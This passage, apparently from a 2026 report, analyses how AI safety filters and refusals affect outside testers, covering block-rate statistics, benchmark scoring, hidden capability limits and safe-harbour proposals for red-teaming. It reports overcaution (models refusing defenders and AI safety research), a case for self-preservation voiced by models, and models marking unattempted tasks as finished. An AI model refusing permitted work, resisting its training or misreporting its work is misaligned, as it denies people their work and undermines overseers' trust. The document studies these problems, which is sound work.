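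A filter's reported block rate also depends on what the company counts. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain a single question or several hours of programming, so this rate cannot be compared with a rate per request. Even a low block rate per step can interrupt many long tasks. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, a 100-step task has a 39% chance of being blocked at least once. If each request has an independent 60% chance of being blocked, a tester has about a 6% chance of getting three in a row past the filter.

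A developer can check for this before launch by collecting requests that testers really send and running them through the filter. The number needed comes from asking how high the true block rate *p* could be if the filter blocks none of *n* requests. With 95% confidence, the limit is where

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a filter blocks none of 300 requests, the estimated upper limit on its true block rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 requests without a block. If the filter blocks one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

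These requests have to come from testers. If the developer drew 300 at random from the day's traffic in the example, there would be a 74% chance that none came from a tester. The requests also have to differ from one another, because 300 rewordings of the same question mostly measure how the filter handles that question.

### What the refusal studies found

Campbell and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI studied 2,390 exchanges from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The exchanges involved three models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3. All the requests came from defenders at an authorised event, so they treated every refusal as a mistake. This is a little too generous to the defenders, because one request asks for a tool that tries default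 passwords on every web application in a network, and a careful human expert might hesitate over that too.

The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused most often, at 19.5%, and Llama least, at 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of requests without such words. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, 34.3% of requests about analysing malware, and none about reading logs.

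The models refused students more often when their requests indicated that they had permission. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers rewrote requests to remove those signs, the rate fell to 13.7%. The researchers suggest the models may have learned to treat a claim of permission as a trick, since attackers often make the same claim.

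The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. A program counted refusals by searching the answers for set phrases. When three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. The program searched for phrases such as "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. It would then overcount most among the security-related requests that had the highest refusal rates.

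Some of the groups are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained the attack-related words and about 135 mentioned authorisation. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests that had both, appears to rest on about ten requests. For the rewriting test, the paper reports no comparison in which the researchers asked the original question again. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some refusals might have disappeared without the rewriting.

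In a further analysis, the researchers trained programs to predict refusals from different kinds of information, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether the request contained attack-related words or claims of permission scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the request's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have refused requests whose general meaning was close to something harmful, so deleting a few words from a blocklist would probably not have helped the students much.

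Refusals have also affected AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the tool results. The study found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less, and OpenAI's GPT-5 did not show similar refusals.

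Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 gave several reasons for refusing. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, for example by arguing that a model's efforts to preserve itself were valid in some circumstances. Sometimes they said that they should not help train themselves, or that a change this broad needed human approval first. The institute varied the tasks to see which features affected refusals. Replacing the safety aims with ordinary ones, such as improving a model's mathematics, greatly reduced refusals. Changing the research target from the assistant itself to a different model made no difference overall. The aim of the research therefore seems to have had the most effect on refusals.

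Souly and colleagues chose the safety aims partly because earlier versions of these models had reacted to them, so the refusal rates are probably higher than a typical safety researcher would have seen. But the institute also met two refusals in its own daily work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format some text because it described test scenarios from this study. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use. It agreed to the second task after the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers explaining why the work was important, but the early Opus 4.5 still refused. An explanation can therefore help with some models and not others, and the competition results suggest that a short claim of permission may do harm.

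When Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 worked without a user, they often marked tasks as finished without attempting them. This is worse for a researcher than an open refusal, because a batch of 500 jobs might look complete when some were never started.

The institute's follow-up in April 2026 found much less of this problem. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, tested four newer Claude models and found refusal rates close to zero for Claude Mythos Preview and a preview of Claude Opus 4.7. But all four models sometimes completed only part of a task, so a low refusal rate does not guarantee that the research got done.

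The cause is only partly known. The experiments suggest that the models refused because of the aim of the research. The models gave the same reason, but a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. Neither the experiments nor the explanations show which part of the training led these models to refuse. Later models hardly refuse, which suggests that the behaviour was an accident of training that a developer can correct, rather than an unavoidable result of making a model cautious.

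### The complaints about blocked security work

Claude Opus 4.7 illustrates why the model and the filter need separate checks. The preview almost never refused safety research in the institute's tests, but Anthropic added a cybersecurity filter when it released the model in April 2026, and security researchers soon complained about blocked work.

The filter covered two categories, which Anthropic described on a help page. One was work with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. The other was "high risk dual use", meaning work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a weakness in a program. Security testers do a lot of this dual-use work because they often have to exploit a weakness to find out whether it is dangerous.

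Users posted more than 30 complaints in April on the public page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the trade publication SC Media's summary of a report by The Register. They said Claude had flagged harmless material, including teaching material from a cybersecurity lab, as a breach of the usage policy. Some said that they had an approved exemption for security work, but that the system failed to recognise it when they used the data interface.

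The company cannot calculate a block rate from thirty complaints, because nobody knows how many security researchers used the model without trouble or gave up without complaining. But the report about exemptions is useful even if it came from only a few people, because it describes a specific fault that the company can check by counting blocks on accounts it has already approved.

Complaints continued with Claude Fable 5. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the model was back with the stricter filter that followed Amazon's discovery. Three days later, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* (roughly, "They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"; Antipov, 2026), on a Russian security news site, described disappointed users and a model that blocked programmers' requests even when there was no real threat. *Anthropic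 loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) noted that users had also reported that harmless requests set off the filters and that some sessions stopped partway through a task.

All of these complaints concern Anthropic. Without comparable figures from other developers, we cannot know whether its filters hinder security researchers more than theirs do.

### The case for starting strict

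Anthropic did not deny that its filters blocked harmless work, but argued that it needed a strict filter to release Fable 5 at all. The company's tests had shown that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general release by weeks or months. Blocking almost all biology let programmers and everyone else use the model in the meantime.

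There are good reasons for a filter to cover more than the obviously dangerous requests, since attackers can break a plan into innocent-looking steps or present it as ordinary research. Anthropic also expected well-funded attackers to keep trying, because the model's abilities were valuable to them. Before the launch, outside researchers in a reward programme had spent more than 1,000 hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a filter on almost any request. But the British institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Covering a wider range of requests gives some protection against methods nobody has found yet.

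According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic also tried its cybersecurity filters on a less capable model, Opus 4.7, and planned to use the results when it released more powerful ones. Starting with the less dangerous model was sensible, but the trial would have been more useful to outsiders if the company had published how often the filters blocked security researchers.

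Campbell and colleagues object that strict safeguards mainly burden defenders, since attackers can use models that lack them. How far this is true depends on the task. For the weaknesses in Amazon's example, less capable models could do the same work, so a blocked attacker lost little. The case for a strict filter is much stronger when only the newest model can do the task, because a blocked attacker then has no other model to use.

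The fallback is also less useful to testers than to other users. An answer from Opus 4.8 may satisfy someone who wants a bug fixed, but it doesn't show a tester what Fable 5 would do with the same request, and it may make the test score misleading.

I think a developer can most easily defend starting with strict filters when the harm would be catastrophic, the model's abilities are new, and the developer has committed to a date for reviewing the filters.

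### How the filters loosened

Anthropic changed the filters on its Fable models several times in the five months after the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change | What the filters still stopped or diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Launch with deliberately broad filters | Most biology and chemistry, and offensive cybersecurity |
| July | Fable 5 | Stricter cybersecurity filter | More harmless coding and debugging than before |
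| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Users may look for software weaknesses; about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session | Penetration testing, writing exploits, scanning compiled programs for weaknesses |
| November | Fable 5.2 | New model, with strong filters still in place | Some cybersecurity and biology work, for which organisations can apply to use Mythos 5.2 |

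The August change mainly helped people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Anthropic retrained the classifier and confirmed that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. The announcement gives no figure for how many harmful requests the old and new filters missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

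The September change helped security researchers more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes the 60% reduction partly to a rule change that let the model look for weaknesses but not develop ways to exploit them. It describes the reduction as a fall in false positives in one place and a fall in interventions in another. These differ because the old filter was following the company's rules when it stopped someone from looking for weaknesses, so those interventions were not false positives. Two outside organisations tested the new filters, the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical way past them.

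Neither percentage shows how often the filter blocks testers. In the invented example, suppose the developer reduces the number of blocked requests from ordinary users by 90% and changes nothing for testers. Total false positives fall by 80%, from about 5,595 to 1,100, but the filter still blocks 60% of the testers' requests.

By October, anyone could use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security problems, find weaknesses in their own source code and fix known ones. The help page for Anthropic's scheme for vetted security professionals, *Cyber Verification Program*, warns that the filters may still interrupt malware analysis and tests of whether an exploit works. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic keeps the same division between a filtered model for everyone and a less restricted one for approved organisations.

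In November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reported complaints that Claude Opus 5.5 was blocking reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates without its source code. People use it to copy games, and security researchers use it to find out what malware does. By the end of 2026, the filters had become more permissive for many users but still restricted some of the work that outside testers most need to do.

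### What to measure and publish after launch

The developer should publish block rates for separate groups of users as well as for all users together. It can identify some testers from verified accounts and invite others to label their own work. Neither group will be typical of all testers, since people who distrust the developer are less likely to sign up. The developer can reduce this problem by running a fixed collection of requests donated by testers through every new version of the filter. This test would have shown how the July filter affected harmless security work before the complaints arrived.

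It also helps to measure the filter's effect by type of task. A security researcher who mostly reads logs may never trigger the filter, while one who analyses malware triggers it all day. Averaging the two would again hide how often the filter affects the malware analyst.

The company should report each rate with the number of requests it is based on. If the filter blocks 600 of 1,000 requests from testers, the true rate is probably between 57% and 63%. But if all 1,000 came from five people working on similar problems, the rate for testers in general could lie well outside that range. People should also review a random sample of the blocked requests, because an automated count cannot show which blocks were mistakes. The company should count refusals by the model, blocks by the filter and fallbacks separately, and record unfinished tasks where it can.

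A company could improve all these figures by letting more attacks through, so it should publish alongside them how many known attacks the filter missed in tests, preferably tests run by outsiders. It can reasonably withhold some details. A list of subjects the filter handles badly would help an attacker choose one, but a block rate for approved security researchers would reveal very little. If a detailed breakdown is too risky to publish, the company could give it to a government institute, which could publish a summary.

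The company should track appeals separately, recording the median wait, how long the slowest tenth of users waited, and how often it changed its decision. Anthropic's help page sets a target of seven business days for a decision, or a request for more information, on applications to its verification scheme. This target doesn't show how long applicants actually wait, and it is for applications rather than appeals against individual mistaken blocks. If a tester is blocked on launch day and waits seven business days for an answer, many customers will have already chosen the model by then. The company should also count blocks on users it has already approved, since there should be close to none for the work it approved.

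Finally, each restriction should have a review date from the day it starts. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it hoped to narrow the filters as soon as possible, but it gave no date. It loosened the biology filter about two months later and the cybersecurity filter the month after that. This was fairly quick, but a university laboratory deciding in June whether to postpone a study could not have known when the filters would change. The company might keep a restriction after a review, for example because attacks have increased, but it should then publish the reason, the current block rate for testers and the date of the next review. It should hold the review earlier if it releases a new model or makes a major change to the filter, because the old figures will no longer show how often testers are blocked.

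## Keeping independent test results valid when filters intervene

A filter that blocks a tester's question also changes the tester's results. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, independent evaluators had to decide how to score the model on questions that its filters kept from reaching it. On one science test, the model ranked either second or 94th, depending on that decision.

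Anthropic withdrew the model later in June under a US government directive and brought it back on 1 July with a stricter filter. Evaluators who retested it then had to work out how much of any change in its score came from the filter.

### Where a blocked question went

Evaluators' results depended partly on how they accessed the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results released with the model, describes three arrangements. In the chat apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered blocked questions as a fallback, and the user saw a notice saying so. Through the API, the default was a refusal with a reason, though developers could request the fallback. Some other products always used the fallback and reported it as a separate event.

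According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, which some evaluators used to run their tests, worked in this last way. The switch appeared in the log but not in the text of the answer, so an evaluator who kept only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8.

Refusals are also easy to miss. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a refusal arrives as a normal response, so a testing program that checks only for errors keeps running. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that in Inspect, the institute's software for testing models, a refused question typically scores zero unless the evaluator changes the settings. That score is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

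Turning on the fallback avoids the zeros, but once Opus 4.8 has answered, the data interface no longer reports which policy the original request triggered. In a long conversation, the system can also send later turns to Opus 4.8 without a new refusal, so if one early step in a task is flagged, Opus 4.8 may complete much of the rest.

Two careful evaluators could get different scores from the same questions, depending on how they access the model and which testing software they use. In June, Anthropic did not offer its built-in fallback for questions sent in batches or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, cloud services that also sell access to Claude. Inspect includes one agent program that retries a refused step three times by default and another that does not retry at all. When a second model marks the answers, a filter can block that model as well.

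### Three ways to score the same test

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and a filter blocks 40 of the questions. The model answers 57 of the other 60 correctly (95%), and a fallback model answers 32 of the blocked 40 correctly (80%).

| What the evaluator does with the blocked questions | Calculation | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 57 ÷ 100 | 57% | How much of this work a customer can do with the model alone |
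| Accepts the fallback model's answers | (57 + 32) ÷ 100 | 89% | How much a customer can do with the fallback on |
| Leaves them out | 57 ÷ 60 | 95% | How well the model does on the questions that the filter lets through |

All three scores are correct, but they can produce different rankings. A rival model that scores 90% with no filter is far ahead if blocked questions count as failures, one point ahead if the fallback answers count, and five points behind if the evaluator leaves the blocked questions out.

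The 95% may not reflect the model's true ability, because the filter chose the 60 questions by subject, so they are not a fair sample of the test. If the filter removed the biology questions and left the physics ones, the score is no evidence about biology. Without the filter, the model could have scored anywhere from 57% on all 100 questions, if it failed all 40 blocked questions, to 97%, if it got them all right.

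Leaving questions out is fairer when every model is scored on the same reduced set, but it still needs care because the omitted questions can change the ranking. The software company Tessl compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both had completed, and Fable 5 led by 92.9 to 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had left out 26 tasks, fewer than 3% of the total, that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. If Fable 5 gets zero on those tasks, its score drops to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 takes the lead as long as it averaged more than about 32 on them.

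None of these scores measures what someone could do with the model after getting past the filter. On a subject that the filter always blocks, the fallback score is the score of Opus 4.8. For this reason, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic. Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filters, scores far higher on tests such as writing exploits. A government judging the danger of theft or of a broken safeguard needs the unfiltered result, while a company choosing a product needs one of the filtered ones.

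### What evaluators found in June

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and published the blended result. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. This is consistent with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions, because most customers ask fewer graduate-level science questions than a benchmark contains.

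Fable 5 came first on the index with 64.9. The fallback probably made little difference to that total. If Fable 5 would have scored 15 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the diverted tasks, the blended score understated its ability by about 1.2 points (0.08 × 15). But rankings often depend on differences that small. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reported that by late July the index had Claude Opus 5 at 61 and Fable 5 "with fallback" at 60. If the filter was still diverting a similar share of tasks, the fallback alone could account for that gap.

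Vals AI, another testing company, got so many refusals through the data interface that it also turned on the fallback. It published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5's score on the company's main index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

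If both GPQA scores come from the same run, they also show roughly how many questions the filter blocked. Opus 4.8 must have supplied the 37.6-point difference, so the filter blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. Fable 5 got 55.6% right without help, so the filter blocked at most 44.4%. The hypothetical test with 40 blocked questions is therefore realistic.

Long tasks are harder to score because two models may work on the same one. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of more than 1,000 professional tasks whose outcomes a program can check, developed with over 250 industry experts. When its evaluators ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, the filter sometimes moved a task to Opus 4.8 partway through. The evaluators calculated separate pass rates for the tasks Fable 5 did alone (22.8%) and the tasks Opus 4.8 joined (17.6%). The overall pass rate was 22.0%.

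*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the share of refused tasks as about 35%, but this does not fit the pass rates. If *d* is the share of tasks that Opus 4.8 joined, then

22.8 × (1 − *d*) + 17.6 × *d* = 22.0, which gives *d* ≈ 15%

A 35% share would have produced an overall rate of 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and diversions differently, but without an explanation it is safer not to rely on either share.

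The pass rates are still useful because they suggest that the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered Fable 5's result. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it must have done at least as well on the diverted tasks, which therefore do not seem to have been harder. However, the differences are only a few points, and other models might find different tasks hard.

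### What changed with the July filter

Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the June and July releases on the company's own tests. BridgeBench, a coding benchmark, also tested the model before and after.

| Test | June | July |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor, connecting software systems | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Mercor, finding faults from a running system's records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Mercor, professional office tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |
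| BridgeBench, debugging | 86.2 | 25.9 |

The losses were almost entirely in debugging. Mercor attributes its result to the new filter. The timing and the type of task support this, but comparing only two dates cannot rule out other changes. If the filter caused the whole drop in debugging, it must have affected at least 19 of every 100 tasks.

BridgeBench recorded a much larger fall, which may be due as much to its scoring as to the filter. If it counted blocked tasks as zero and nothing else changed, a fall of that size would mean the filter blocked about 70% of all tasks. If the blocked tasks had gone to Opus 4.8 as a fallback, it would probably have solved some of them, and the score would have fallen less.

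Fable 5's rating on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, barely changed. Most people's questions there probably didn't trigger the filter. Someone choosing a general assistant could reasonably rely on the Arena rating, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted a model for debugging.

### The safeguard that testers could not see

All three scoring rules require the evaluator to know which questions the filter affected. In the first days after the launch, Anthropic's hidden limits on help with frontier AI development made this impossible for tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. The model answered these requests less well than it could have, without refusing or switching to Opus 4.8.

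*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a passage from the original system card that named three methods. Prompt modification alters the user's request before the model reads it. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the company adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, here to make the model less useful for certain work.

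Suppose a hidden limit affects 40 of the 100 questions in the earlier example, and the model gets 20 of them right instead of the 38 it would normally get. The evaluator reports a score of 77%, when the unrestricted score would have been 95%. People who study whether AI can speed up AI research would have been the most exposed to this error, since their tests use the tasks that Anthropic had limited. They would have underestimated an ability that the company itself considered risky.

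Anthropic imposed the restriction to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It hid the limits because users can probe a visible safeguard, according to a company statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Visible safeguards therefore have to be robust, which takes time. By hiding the limits, Anthropic could make them narrower and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

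This argument has some merit, because each visible block shows an attacker that an attempt failed, and the attacker can keep rewording the request until a version gets through. But anyone could already read in the system card that the limits existed, so a determined competitor could have looked for them by comparing Fable 5's answers with another model's. An honest researcher with no reason to make that comparison was more likely to accept a weakened answer as the model's best.

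*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports objections to the limits. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which he thought would increase the imbalance of power. Making the limits visible removes the secrecy but does not address Howard's objection. Willison also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

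Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy the day after the launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company changed the system card on 11 June, and flagged requests now get the same visible fallback or refusal as requests on the other restricted subjects. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

This exchange was good for testers because they can count a visible false positive, report it and rescore the test without it, but they can't correct for a weakened answer they don't know about. If a developer still believes it must hide a limit from the public, it could tell vetted evaluators after each test how many of their answers the limit affected. An attacker would learn much less from that total than from an immediate response to every attempt.

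### Private questions and the 30-day rule

The 30-day storage rule led the ARC Prize Foundation to withhold its secret questions. The rule covered all traffic to Fable 5, even from business customers who had previously arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing. Some attacks spread many requests across sessions and accounts, and Anthropic cannot connect them if it deletes each request immediately. Anthropic promised not to train models on the stored data and to log every time a person looked at it.

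ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires a zero-retention agreement from every company whose model the foundation tests. The puzzles are meant to measure how a model handles problems it has not seen, and a leaked puzzle no longer does that. The foundation calls the set it uses for leading models "semi-private" because it has to send the puzzles to the companies' servers and accepts that some may leak over time. It also compares scores on public and secret puzzles, since a narrowing gap can indicate leaks. It releases a new version of the test about once a year.

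Anthropic's promise not to train on the puzzles removed only part of the risk, because someone could still steal or mishandle a stored copy. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it harder for the foundation to refuse the next company that asked. But Anthropic could not easily exempt every customer who claimed to have sensitive data without missing the attacks it was looking for.

The delay mattered because scores in this field go out of date quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the foundation's tests, the best model released in early July scored 7.8%, while GPT-6, released on 2 September, scored 99.95%. A result that arrived three months late would have been little use to anyone choosing between models in June. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported in July that ARC Prize put "Fable-class" models at around 20%. The foundation's official table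 still has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5, so the 20% should not be treated as verified.

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic changed its storage rule less than three months after the launch, after complaints from business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the new arrangement, in which customers can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse and send warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Until this system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any storage. OpenAI had already announced a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

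The foundation eventually published scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Fable 5.2, which came out in November, has scores on all three tests, including 97.7% on ARC-AGI-3. The table omits the date of the Fable 5 test and the terms on which Anthropic handled the puzzles. The foundation's policy still requires zero retention, so Anthropic probably agreed to it.

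Other evaluators cannot count on the same terms. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy, 30-day storage remains the default for Fable 5.2. The temporary exemption is for eligible customers' "own internal business applications", and Anthropic may change or withdraw it. The policy does not mention evaluators, so a university laboratory with a private test set has to ask whether its work qualifies.

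A developer could settle this by naming evaluators with private test sets as an eligible group. The risk from an evaluator is easier to control than the risk from an ordinary customer, because the evaluator can say in advance how many questions it will send and when. The developer can limit the account to that test and keep the real-time filters running.

### What developers and evaluators should report

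By late 2026, Anthropic had put filters that can refuse a request on recent Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as well as Fable, so evaluators now need a standard way to report what the filters did. Much of the work falls to the developer, because an evaluator cannot report a switch that the system did not record. Developers should:

- state in every response which model answered and whether a filter intervened, in a form that a program can read
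- keep the reason for a block even when a fallback model supplies the answer
- provide the same information in apps, through the data interface and on other companies' cloud services
- give each version of the filter a number and a date, and warn evaluators before changing it
- publish the storage terms for private test sets before the model goes on sale
- label their own scores as filtered or unfiltered, as Anthropic's system card does

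The version number matters because a filter can change while the model's name stays the same. After 1 July, an undated score for "Claude Fable 5" could have been measured with either filter, and which filter was in place made a large difference on debugging tests.

Evaluators should label what they tested accurately, even if the label is clumsy, as in "Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 fallback". They should also report the test date, how they accessed the model and the number of retries, and check a sample of the logs by hand. For a composite index, they should report a block rate for each test, because an index like that of Vals AI can stay almost level while the score on one subject falls sharply. If evaluators leave out blocked questions, they should remove the same questions for every model they compare. After a major change to the filter, they should rerun a fixed part of the test.

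Evaluators don't have to agree on one scoring rule. For tests with right and wrong answers, an evaluator can publish four numbers: questions asked, questions blocked, correct answers from the model and correct answers from the fallback. In the worked example, these are 100, 40, 57 and 32, and a reader can calculate all three scores from them. The evaluator should separately list long tasks that both models worked on, since both may have contributed to a correct result.

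## Admitting legitimate testers and protecting them from account bans

Evaluators need an account to test a model, and the developer can close it. There are two main ways to keep legitimate testers from losing access. One is a safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to punish good-faith testing. The other is verified access, in which the developer checks who people are and loosens the restrictions for those it approves. By late 2026, the leading developers had put far more work into verified access, mainly for cybersecurity, than into safe harbours.

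### How the fear of a ban limits testing

Suppose a company automatically suspends any account after 30 blocked requests. An ordinary user who has 0.5% of requests blocked will reach that limit after about 6,000 requests, while a tester who has 60% blocked will reach it after about 50. The company may then suspend the tester without any employee looking at what the tester was doing.

A ban can disrupt much more of a laboratory's work than one experiment, because researchers often depend on the same account for other work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, after he helped show that the image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The company gave no warning or explanation. Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions,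 and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

Other researchers adjust their work to avoid the same treatment. According to Longpre and colleagues, many wait for someone else to go first and then copy whatever that person got away with. Some choose milder subjects, such as text instead of disturbing images, or share their findings only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama 2, which they could run on their own computers without risking an account ban. That was sensible, but the public learns less from these tests about the closed products that most people use.

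These observations come from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who wanted the rules to change. The conversations also left out people who had given up on such research.

OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT while gathering evidence for its copyright suit. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The paper gives no example of an AI developer suing a safety researcher, but a university lawyer who reads these statements may well advise against the research.

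### What researchers asked for in 2024

Longpre and colleagues conducted the policy review in the Stanford brief, covering seven developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere). They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers affected, so outsiders cannot judge how many cases there were or whether any suspensions were reasonable. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process.

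In March 2024, the researchers published their proposal with an open letter, which more than 350 researchers and advocates signed, according to Stanford HAI. They asked companies for two sets of promises.

| Safe harbour | The company promises | What this gives the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | To make no claim under US copyright law for getting around technical protections | One less ground for a lawsuit |
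| Legal | To treat the research as "authorized" under the main US anti-hacking law | Protection against a claim of illegal access |
| Legal | To waive terms of use that forbid the research, for that research only | Permission to try to break the model's protections |
| Legal | To make it known that the tester acted in good faith if someone else sues | Some help against third parties |
| Technical | Not to limit research because it may hurt the company's interests | Protection for unflattering work |
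| Technical | To offer independent, transparent and timely review of research proposals | A way to get approval before starting |
| Technical | To offer a transparent appeal if it restricts an account | A chance to correct a mistake |
| Technical | To restore accounts it penalised for good-faith research | The account back |

In return, testers would examine only the systems the company had listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would not disrupt services or deliberately look at other people's data. If they came across such data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

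The technical promise is weaker than the legal one because the company would commit only to "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise testers, whereas it would promise unconditionally not to sue anyone who followed the rules. Both promises depend on who decides whether a tester acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues considered removing this "sole discretion" the most important condition of a legal safe harbour. Otherwise, a company could withdraw protection from a tester who found something embarrassing.

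No company can promise immunity from criminal law. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in some countries, even when done to test a filter, so governments would have to protect that work.

### Who had adopted the protections by late 2026

OpenAI responded first, extending its existing safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft, although the exact scope remained unclear. Cohere allowed deliberate stress tests and attacks if testers disclosed what they found, but made no explicit legal promise, as researchers noted in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

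On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that any business can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, businesses that adopt it promise not to take legal action against authorised researchers and to support them if third parties do. These promises cover most of the legal safe harbour, and they apply to research on AI safety and unexpected behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws.

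CyberScoop named no leading AI developer among the adopters and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control of outside research. OpenAI selected the members of its testing network and assigned their work, which for some was only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protected people who tested "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and did only what was necessary to prove it. The company wrote that it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

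This wording suits someone who finds one vulnerability in a server, but it fits badly with a study that sends 10,000 requests to estimate how often a model gives racist answers. Such a study has no single vulnerability to report, and it needs many examples to get a reliable figure.

By late 2026, OpenAI and Cohere had adopted parts of the 2024 proposal, but no leading developer appears to have made both sets of promises in full.

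### Could attackers pose as researchers?

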